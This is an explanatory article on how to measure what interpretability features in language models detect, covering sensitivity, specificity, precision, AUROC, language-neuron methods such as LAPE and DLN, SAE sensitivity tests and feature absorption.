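# Measuring what an internal model feature detects without fixing a threshold

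## What it means to say that a feature detects something

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these numbers mean, very often find that one number rises when a certain idea appears in the text, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program, or a request for help with something dangerous. They then say that the number "detects" the idea, and they usually support this by counting how often it exceeds some cutoff. That count depends on the cutoff, on which texts were tested, and sometimes on how common the idea is among them. Detection can also be measured without a fixed cutoff, and most of the methods for doing so are older than language models.

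### Neurons, SAE latents and probes

A feature is any single number one can read from inside a model for a given input. Its activation is its value on that input, which may be a token (a word or a piece of one), a passage or an image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" in the same broad sense, for anything that takes the network's input and returns one number.

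The simplest feature is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one number. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what the neuron will respond to. Neurons often activate for several unrelated concepts, a problem called polysemanticity, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues) describes. One suspected cause, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also gives, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own neuron.

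Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this problem. An SAE is a separate network trained to express a model's internal state as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. If x is the model's internal state on some token, each SAE feature, or latent, computes max(0, w·x + b), where w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned offset. The SAE then approximates x by adding up fixed directions, one per latent, each scaled by that latent's activation. Training penalises errors in this approximation. It also penalises activation, so most latents are exactly zero on most tokens. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and in all three SAEs fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

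A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal state to predict a label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests. He recorded the model's state after one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens of the prompt, put each coordinate on a common scale, and computed w·x + b. This is nearly the formula for an SAE latent, but researchers choose a probe's concept first and then train w to separate labelled examples (450 in one of Tsatsos's set-ups), whereas a neuron or latent exists before anyone has named it. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a linear classifier can recover from a frozen model, and, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, later work used them as safety monitors.

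Labels such as "harmful request" make these numbers usable, because people can reason about a "code error" latent but not about latent number 1,013,764. For example, Lindsey and colleagues used features from a close relative of the SAE to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. Looking more widely across the network, they found features for particular dangers that feed into general "harmful request" features, which feed into refusal. That finding would be hard to state without names for the features. Researchers choose these names by reading text on which a feature is active, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "very rough interpretations". Labelling a probe has a more practical purpose, since a score for "harmful request" can trigger an alarm.

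### The detection claim and two others

A feature detects a concept C if its activations are higher on inputs that contain C (the positive set) than on inputs that do not (the negative set). The activations of the two sets nearly always overlap, so this is a claim about the sets, not about every pair of inputs. If one input is drawn at random from each set, the positive input will have the higher activation more often than not. The more often this happens, the better the detector, and measuring it does not require a threshold for what counts as a high activation.

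Showing that a feature detects something also requires testing it on negatives, inputs that lack that thing. Oikarinen and colleagues say a good label should describe which inputs cause high activation "and which do not", and people tend to neglect the second half. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from memory research. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to every face. The answers are 100% correct but worthless as evidence of memory, because someone with complete amnesia who says "yes" to everything would score the same. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake". Similarly, a feature that is on for 100 out of 100 harmful requests might be on for every request, so that result alone doesn't show that it detects harmful ones.

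Whether a feature detects something is a separate question from whether it affects the model's behaviour. The "code error" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet activates on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. Templeton and colleagues note that this is evidence only that the latent responds to bugs. To show an effect on behaviour, they forced the latent to a high value while the model was processing correct code, and the model made up an error message. A latent can also be strongly active but have little effect on the output. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they somewhat cherry-picked this prompt, but one case is enough to show that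 this can happen.

That a feature detects C also does not mean that it represents only C. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is on for the dogs and the cat. It detects dogs, in that it is on for both and off for three of the four other animals, but it actually responds to pets. Researchers call a feature monosemantic when it represents only one thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a tidy pattern of activations is not enough to make a feature monosemantic. The feature must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. If that is right, a high detection score at most suggests that a feature is monosemantic.

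### One table, four numbers

Most published detection claims depend on a threshold, a cutoff above which an activation counts as "on". The test results then fit in a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented numbers for a "harmful request" feature tested on 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests.

| | Feature on | Feature off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
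| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (also called recall, hit rate or true positive rate) is the share of positives on which the feature is on, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negatives on which the feature is off, 855 out of 900, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives on which the feature is on, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Each of these measures uses a single row of the table.

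Precision is calculated within the "on" column, as the share of "on" inputs that really contain the concept: 80 out of 125, or 64%. Because that column mixes harmful and harmless requests, precision depends on how many of each went into the test. The share of all inputs that contain the concept is the base rate, here 10%. On a test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests of the same sort, the same feature at the same threshold would be on for about 400 of the harmful ones and 25 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity would still be 80%, specificity 95% and the false positive rate 5%, but precision would rise to 400 out of 425, or 94%, because the base rate is now 50%.

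When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can give mostly false positives. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914), a medical article, describes a hypothetical blood test that is right 95% of the time, both for people with the disease and for people without it. Doctors give it to 1,000 feverish patients, of whom 20 have the disease. The test comes back positive for 19 of those 20 and for 49 of the other 980, so about 70% of the positive results are wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula for this calculation.

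Researchers still usually label a feature by reading only the texts on which it is active. In the table, those texts all come from the "on" column, so they can support an estimate of precision but leave out the 20 harmful requests on which the feature was off. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) criticize SAE research on this point in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, because activating examples do not show how reliably a latent activates on similar text.

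Papers use different names for these measures. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active, which is precision in the table above. Oikarinen and colleagues call precision "recall" and sensitivity "precision", because they treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth. Anyone who compares scores across papers by name alone will therefore sometimes confuse precision with sensitivity.

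These measures come from medicine and psychology. In medicine, Jacob Yerushalmy usually gets the credit for introducing the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" in 1947, though researchers working on blood tests for syphilis had been estimating both quantities since the early 1900s. In psychology, Wixted traces signal detection theory to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a sensation as a noisy measurement, and to Wilson Tanner and John Swets, who in 1954 applied the idea to yes-or-no judgements. According to the Association for Psychological Science's award citation, *John Swets*, Swets borrowed the theory from the radar experts of the Second World War and played a key part in bringing it into the study of perception and eventually into medical diagnosis.

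### What "threshold-free" means

Changing the threshold changes every count in a two-by-two table. Wixted describes two imaginary participants who take a face test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the second says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. They score 84% and 74% correct overall, but their memories may be about equally good. If memory strength follows bell curves of equal width for old and new faces, both sets of answers fit a pair of curves about two standard deviations apart, and the second person simply says "old" more readily. Similarly, a feature's accuracy can differ by ten points between two thresholds even though its activations separate the two groups equally well in both cases.

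A threshold-free measure can summarize performance over all cutoffs. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from the highest activation to the lowest, and the area under it (AUROC) reduces the curve to one number. Another measure, d-prime, avoids cutoffs by comparing the average activations of the two groups. These measures remove the choice of threshold but leave several other choices, some of which matter as much.

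Measuring what a feature detects requires deciding what counts as one input. Suppose a latent is wrongly active on 1% of harmless tokens. If those errors were independent, it would be active at least once in about 87% of harmless 200-token passages. The same latent could therefore be a good detector if we count tokens and a poor one if we count passages. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a probe whose threshold flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces (a trace is the record of an AI agent's whole session) and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, which are pieces of a trace. These figures could not go into one table because the first counts traces and the second counts chunks.

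Someone also has to decide which inputs contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues list options including existing labelled data, human raters, a second model's predictions, and text written to follow an instruction, which then serves as the label. The choice can change what the concept is. In Tsatsos's main data, "unsafe" marks prompts that a well-calibrated model should refuse. In the additional test set, the harmful prompts are ones that a benchmark's moderation process classified as toxic. A probe for "harmful requests" may do better by one standard than the other.

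Test results also depend on which negatives are included and on the population the test set is meant to represent. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the proportion of positives changes only if the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same. Tsatsos found that the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and concluded that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The test set behind that figure has 2,474 prompts: 655 toxic ones, 1,319 that only sound harmful, and 500 ordinary instructions. It is a sensible set for catching a probe that relies on alarming words, but it is presumably nothing like the traffic of a chat service, where ordinary requests far outnumber the rest. If the prompts that only sound harmful are the harder negatives, replacing some of them with ordinary instructions would raise the AUROC, which uses no fixed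 threshold, even though the probe had not changed.

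## How an activation rate is computed and what it discards

To compute an activation rate, a researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, records the feature's activation on each one, and picks a threshold t. The rate is the share of inputs whose activation exceeds t. For activations a₁ to a_N, this is (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ > t], where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the feature's sensitivity on a positive set and its false positive rate on a negative set.

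Turning activations into "on" and "off" discards most of what the researcher recorded. An activation barely above the cutoff counts the same as one fifty times higher. This is harmless if positive and negative examples mostly fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but it can hide a large difference if they fall on the same side.

### Four kinds of cutoff

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 20 on ten inputs. Its activation rate is 90% with a cutoff at zero and 50% with a cutoff of 2.5. If "on" means more than half the maximum activation, only the 20 qualifies and the rate is 10%. If "on" means the top fifth of activations, the rate is 20%, as it would be for any ten distinct values.

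A percentile cutoff fixes the overall activation rate in advance, so the rate is informative only when the cutoff comes from one body of text and the rate from another, or when the same cutoff is applied to two sets of text. A cutoff set at a fraction of the maximum activation depends on a single extreme value. Larger samples usually have a higher maximum, so the rate tends to fall as the sample grows. With a fixed cutoff, rates are hard to compare across features whose activations have different scales. Zero is a natural cutoff only for the kinds of feature where it marks a real "off" state.

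Many methods also apply a second cutoff, to the rates themselves. In research on which neurons respond to which language, a neuron nearly always counts as "on" when its activation is above zero. Researchers then use a percentile, a fixed value or a fraction of the maximum to set how high its rate must be for it to receive a label.

### Tokens, passages and sentences

A feature's activation rate is higher when measured over passages instead of tokens, and it increases with passage length. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of activating the feature, the chance that it activates at least once in a 128-token passage is 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or 12%. For a 2,048-token passage, the chance is 87%.

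Real activations often cluster, since a passage about a bridge mentions the bridge more than once. If the feature always activated in runs of ten tokens, with the same overall token rate, it would activate at least once in only about 1.4% of the short passages and 19% of the long ones. Converting a token rate into a passage rate therefore requires knowing how the activations cluster.

Some methods measure activation rates over both tokens and examples. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, considered only SAE latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. Their examples averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, a latent with an independent 10% chance of being active on each token would be active at least once in 98.5% of examples, so the second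 condition mainly removes latents whose activations are concentrated in a minority of the text.

### How LAPE labels a neuron

The best-known method for finding language neurons is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran models such as LLaMA-2 on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese). For each neuron, they computed the share of each language's tokens on which its activation was above zero. LAPE divides these seven rates by their sum, so they add up to 1, and then takes the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the total and highest when all seven have equal shares.

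For example, a neuron that is on for 70% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.15. One that is on for 60% of tokens in every language has the maximum entropy, 1.95. But a neuron that is on for 7% of French tokens and 0.5% of tokens in each other language also has an entropy of 1.15, because dividing the rates by their sum removes the overall level. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and, to exclude neurons that are hardly ever on, also required a rate above the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

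This selected about 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons. When the researchers set one language's neurons to zero, the model generally got much worse at that language and changed less on the others. Zeroing the French neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 out of 10, but it lowered the rating for Spanish nearly as much, from 3.51 to 2.29. English had only 836 neurons, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Tang and colleagues guessed that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons specific to English.

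LAPE improves on simpler rules by comparing languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) includes a baseline that assigns a neuron to a language if its activation is above zero throughout every sentence in that language. This rule produces large, overlapping sets because a neuron that is always on is assigned to every language. Tang and colleagues' own baseline, which requires a neuron to be on for more than 95% of a language's tokens, has the same weakness and did not pick out neurons with clearly language-specific effects.

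Later users of LAPE have kept the cutoff at zero and changed the other thresholds. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the share of neurons kept from 1% to 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses rate floors of 0.531 for one model and 0.554 for another, and warns that LAPE is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE to SAE latents and replaced the entropy ranking. They assigned a latent to every language in which its rate is at least half its highest rate, then kept only the latents assigned to a single language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (April 2026) still uses both versions of LAPE.

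### Neurons that LAPE misses

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) challenges the cutoff at zero. In the models it studies, a neuron's activation function can output values as low as about −0.28. A neuron's values could be negative in every language but much closer to zero in one, or positive in every language but much higher in one. In either case, its activation rate would be the same in every language (0% or 100%, respectively), and LAPE would show no difference between them.

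The proposed alternative, Distribution-aware Language Neuron selection (DLN), compares whole distributions of activations. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the activations in each language into a histogram with 400 bins. The overlap coefficient of two languages is the area that lies under both histograms, ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv, where p and q are the two distributions and v is the activation. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Wherever the threshold is set, the two languages' activation rates cannot differ by more than one minus this coefficient.

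DLN then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps the neuron if that largest overlap is below a threshold, so it still uses a cutoff, though not one on activations. The threshold is a percentile, normally the lowest 1% across all neurons, which was an overlap of 0.40 on Llama-3.1-8B.

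The researchers tested DLN on Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B-Base, using the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in the neuron's own language. Averaged over the languages, the damage per neuron on Llama was 4.9 times as large for DLN's neurons as for LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as large on FLORES+, a set of translated sentences. The damage to other languages stayed close to zero.

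LAPE and DLN differ most on English. LAPE found 61 English neurons in Llama, and replacing their activations raised the loss (the model's average prediction error per token) by 0.004. DLN found 188, and replacing theirs raised it by 1.47. Across Llama, SmolLM3 and Qwen3-4B, between 63% and 72% of DLN's English neurons had a negative average activation on English text. When the researchers used DLN's English neurons to switch Llama from English to another language, 75% of the outputs were in the intended language, compared with 1% for LAPE's.

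The paper overstates the problem when it calls such neurons undetectable to measures based on positive activation rates. On average, DLN's English neurons in Llama had activations near zero on English and well above zero on the other languages, so many of them should have a lower rate for English. Suppose a neuron is on for 10% of English tokens and 90% of tokens in each of the other six languages. The rates differ greatly, but their entropy is 1.85, close to the maximum, because the six languages have equal rates and make up almost all of the total. In that case LAPE misses the neuron because its entropy formula picks out neurons that are on for few languages, not those that are off for few. Activation rates themselves fail only when a neuron's activations are distributed differently across languages but are above zero about equally often.

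The 4.9-fold advantage also depends partly on the test. DLN selects a neuron for the distance between its activation in one language and its average over the others, and replacing the activation with that average moves it by about the same distance. Distance alone does not seem to explain the damage, since moving random neurons equally far had only about 1% of the effect. But the advantage is much smaller when neurons are set to zero, as Tang and colleagues did. Repeating the per-neuron calculation with the paper's zeroing results for Llama on Wikipedia gives a ratio of about 2.4, and the total damage is slightly lower for DLN than for LAPE, which selects more neurons. For English, zeroing does almost nothing under either method, because the activations of DLN's English neurons were already near zero.

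Chinese is an exception under both tests. DLN assigns only 27 neurons in Llama to Chinese alone, and changing them has almost no effect. Most of the other Chinese neurons belong to groups of languages, mainly a Chinese–Japanese pair, and changing that pair's neurons damages both languages.

### How results change as a percentile cutoff widens

DLN still uses a percentile cutoff, so the researchers tested it at several percentiles, as they should. They defined selectivity as the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others. On SmolLM3, keeping the lowest 1.5% of overlaps gave a selectivity of 146, against 10 for an equal number of LAPE neurons. Keeping the lowest 5% gave 69, against 8 for LAPE. DLN was therefore more selective at both settings, but its advantage fell from about fourteenfold to ninefold.

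*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) shows a larger change. It studies whether models have separate neurons for separate kinds of thinking. Han and colleagues gave six models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a task by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This cutoff applies to neurons ranked by importance instead of to activations, but it raises the same problem.

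| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains at every cutoff, and the difference is always statistically significant. However, the main result, that overlap is more than four times as high within domains as across them, holds only at strict cutoffs. Han and colleagues suggest that the ratio shrinks at wider cutoffs because these include less specialised neurons. They add that some shrinkage is mathematically inevitable because large sets overlap more. This second effect is probably small here, since two random sets that each contain 5% of the same pool would overlap by about 2.6%, far below the 10.2% observed across domains.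 The models therefore probably have some specialised neurons for each domain, but the results don't support a single figure for how separate the domains are.

### The difference between two rates

LAPE compares rates across many languages. With one positive set and one negative set, researchers can subtract one rate from the other. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) to find SAE latents that indicate whether a model knows about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

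They then recorded each latent's activation on the last token of the entity's name. A latent's "known" separation score is the share of known entities on which it is above zero minus the share of unknown entities on which it is above zero. This equals its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. A score of 1 means the latent is on for every known entity and no unknown one, and 0 means it is on for equal shares of both. The "unknown" score subtracts the known share from the unknown share.

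To find latents that work for all four types of entity, Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent whose lowest score across the types was highest. They excluded latents that were on for more than 2% of random tokens, since a latent can separate known names from unknown ones and still be on for much ordinary text. The chosen "known" latent is on for "Michael Jordan", and its "unknown" counterpart is on for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

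The subtraction discards still more information. A latent that is on for 95% of known entities and 35% of unknown ones scores 0.6, and so does one that is on for 60% of known entities and no unknown ones. Anyone choosing between them would want to see both rates, because only the first latent gives false alarms.

The separation score can also be zero when activations differ greatly between positives and negatives. For example, a feature might be tested on 100 positives and 100 negatives, and be on for 60 of each and exactly zero on the rest. Its activations are between 5 and 10 on the 60 positives and below 1 on the 60 negatives. With the cutoff at zero, both rates are 60% and the separation score is 0, so the feature seems to carry no information about the concept. With the cutoff at 3, the rates are 60% and 0%. The AUROC is 0.68, where 0.5 would be chance.

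The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real models. Fereidouni and colleagues plotted neurons and SAE latents that are active for several categories of news story, and found that some have clearly separate ranges of activation for different categories. Counting only whether such a feature is active would make it look equally responsive to all those categories. Ferrando and colleagues stopped using rates when they looked for a latent that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. They expected "subtle variations" in the model's uncertainty, so they compared average activations instead. The latent they found separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.73.

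### The case for counting "on" and "off"

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use activation rates. Zero is a natural "off" state for an SAE latent because training pushes most latents to exactly zero on most tokens. In some designs, training also sets the level below which an activation becomes zero. A latent at zero adds nothing to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's state, so an activation above zero means the latent is contributing.

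This argument is much weaker for ordinary neurons and may not apply at all, depending on where the researcher reads the activation. In Llama and SmolLM3, the model multiplies the number that LAPE uses by a second number before passing on the result. That product is above zero about half the time in every layer, so its activation rate barely differs between languages. When the DLN researchers selected neurons using the product, LAPE's selectivity on Llama fell from 22.8 to 4.5, and DLN's fell from 274 to 194.

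Rates also take little computation and memory, because a researcher needs only one running count per feature and set, and can add up counts from separate batches of text without storing any activations. A reader can understand "on for 70% of French tokens" without knowing the feature's scale. Outliers have little effect on a rate, because an activation large enough to shift an average still adds only one to the count.

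Some evidence suggests that the information activation rates discard is often unnecessary. Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting how often each language's SAE latents were on, ignoring how strongly, and did about as well as fastText, a standard language identification tool. When Tang and colleagues replaced rates with average activations in LAPE, the selected neurons affected the wrong languages more often. But an average is also a single number, so this doesn't show that rates work better than comparing whole distributions.

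The DLN experiments suggest that the useful information an activation rate discards is in how activations are distributed, and that ignoring their scale, as rates do, is an advantage. Replacing the overlap coefficient with a distance measured in units of activation, which grows with the size of the gap between two languages, made the method favour neurons whose activations vary widely, and selectivity on Wikipedia fell from 198 to 81. Recording the distribution takes little more work than counting. DLN selected nearly the same neurons with 10 bins per histogram as with 400, and about 92% of those chosen at either resolution were chosen at both.

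## Measuring sensitivity and specificity in sparse autoencoder features

The studies of language neurons had an easy source of positive examples, because Wikipedia already sorts its articles by language. Nobody has sorted text in general by whether it is about neuroscience. Researchers label most SAE latents from texts that activate them. Those texts include no misses, which are texts that contain the concept but do not activate the latent, so finding misses requires collecting texts that contain the concept without using the latent to choose them.

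Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure for the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. Text written to illustrate a concept may not resemble the text where it usually appears, and a latent may represent something narrower than its label. They settled for a basic check of their Golden Gate Bridge latent, using the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in six languages other than English. The latent was strongly active on all six, and its average activation was higher than any other latent's. This shows that it doesn't depend on English words, but sentences that name the bridge are among the easiest positive examples to detect.

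### Searching ordinary text for misses

Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson described a more systematic test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept, such as "transit infrastructure", was to a passage. It rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens against each of four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had showcased. This method only requires the model to recognise a concept, not to invent examples of it in realistic proportions. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another and with the researchers' spot checks. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to yield enough passages, which left brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

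The researchers counted a latent as detecting the concept if it was active on any of a passage's 128 tokens. Even by this very lenient standard, the showcased latents missed most of the relevant passages, including some that were clearly relevant. Claude gave the top rating for neuroscience to a passage on why axons in the central nervous system don't grow through scar tissue, but the brain sciences latent was off on every token. The transit latent was off for a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attraction latent was off for a description of Angkor Wat.

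The showcased latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% of all latents in the SAEs by the number of highly relevant passages on which they were active. In an SAE with a million latents, about 1,000 rank above a latent at the 0.1% mark. The most sensitive latent for tourist attractions, which responds to histories of such places, was active on every passage rated 9 or 10, but it missed some when the researchers lowered the rating a passage needed to count as a positive. Sensitivity here depends on both this rating cutoff and the activation cutoff. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences seems to respond to accounts of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concern the brain, and the researchers could not interpret the one for transit. Choosing a latent for its sensitivity alone favours latents that are active on a lot of text.

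The misses may occur because several latents share a concept. The researchers found a latent that tends to be active very close to the word "brain", often where the original brain sciences latent is inactive. When they plotted the 50 most responsive latents against the most relevant passages, different groups of latents were active on different kinds of passage. They concluded that one latent's sensitivity does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept, and that a latent's activations "may be subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept". Even so, they could not account for every clear instance of a concept with a combination of interpretable latents. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

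Some misses may also come from overly broad labels rather than unreliable latents, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Templeton and colleagues describe the brain sciences latent as active on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, and in their examples people recommend a book or ask whether to study the subject. The axon passage, by contrast, is a technical paragraph about glycoproteins. If the latent represents people talking about learning neuroscience, its failure to activate on that passage isn't a miss.

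### Testing latents on look-alike texts

Tian and colleagues dealt with this by leaving the label out. For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens of text for activating snippets, each made up of the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They took the ten snippets with the strongest activations and sampled five more, favoring strong activations. They showed all 15 to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it for new texts of the same kind. For a latent that is active on the word "resource" in programming text, the new texts included a question about the resource directory of a Python web application. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the share of ten such texts on which it is active.

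The main test used an SAE with a million latents, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 met the conditions for testing, and most of these scored well on sensitivity. The researchers also gave each latent an interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a description of the latent to predict where it is active. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all the tested latents, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

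Those 82 are 6% of the interpretable latents, which is fewer than the paper's phrase "many interpretable features" might suggest. Some may have scored low by chance, because ten texts give a noisy estimate. If the texts are independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 will still score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time. But it would score 0.2 or lower less than once in 10,000 tries, so the 23 lowest-scoring latents need another explanation. Eight of those 23 had a sensitivity of zero. For three of the eight, Tian and colleagues suspect that the generated texts caused the zero scores, because they began with the target word and gave the model no context before it.

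A latent might fail to activate on a generated text because GPT-4.1-mini wrote a bad look-alike. To check this, the researchers showed human annotators several activating texts for a latent plus one new text, and repeated this for 102 new texts, all paired with latents that had high interpretability scores. Of the new texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 were generated for some other latent. The annotators called 79% of the non-activating texts "indistinguishable" from the activating ones, against 83% of the real activating texts, and found only one of the 62 unrelated. They rated all 16 mismatched texts unrelated or only weakly related. At least one author was among the annotators, but the result is fairly convincing because the annotators could not see which kind of text they were rating.

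Mean sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. At a given size, SAEs with more latents active per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents are active, and the decline with size also appeared in seven other sets of SAEs, each with a different design.

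These averages cover only latents that passed two filters. A latent had to be active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which excludes rare concepts, and at least 90% of its own snippets had to activate it again after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. The second filter removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. It excludes latents that need a long run of context, whose failure on a short generated text would be weak evidence of low sensitivity, but it also excludes latents that are merely erratic. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, mean sensitivity was 0.830 before this filter and 0.983 after it, which implies that the discarded latents were active on only about 55% of their generated texts. The figure of 0.85 to 0.87 for the largest SAEs therefore probably overstates the sensitivity of the typical latent.

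High sensitivity in this test also doesn't justify a broad label. Suppose a latent is labeled "harmful requests" but is on only for requests about poison. GPT-4.1-mini would receive 15 requests about poison and write ten more, and the latent would score 1.0 while missing every request about burglary. Tian and colleagues designed the test this way to judge the latent apart from anyone's description of it. Anyone planning to use the latent to detect harmful requests needs the other kind of test, in which the label defines the positives.

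The researchers also acknowledge that they make little use of activation strength, so a latent whose activation falls just below the SAE's built-in cutoff counts as a complete miss.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that such near-misses are common. They trained GPT-2 SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input, and measured how often a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. Of the latents closest to the cutoff on the original text, 94% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

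Huang and colleagues' results on SAE design conflict with those of Tian and colleagues. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered mean sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, and making the SAE four times as wide had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues used much smaller SAEs and averaged the model's internal state over a whole text before applying them, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict. The choice of texts also affects the results, as the same five trained SAEs scored 0.585 on the 148 pairs of texts used to develop the method and 0.467 on 1,712 fresh pairs.

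### Feature absorption

Some misses follow from the way SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short", even though Gemma can spell that word and a linear probe on the same internal state classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

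The penalty on activation causes this. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leave the general latent off. Suppose the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Representing "short" with two latents then takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activation. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions takes only √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the model's state equally well. Training therefore favours the single latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

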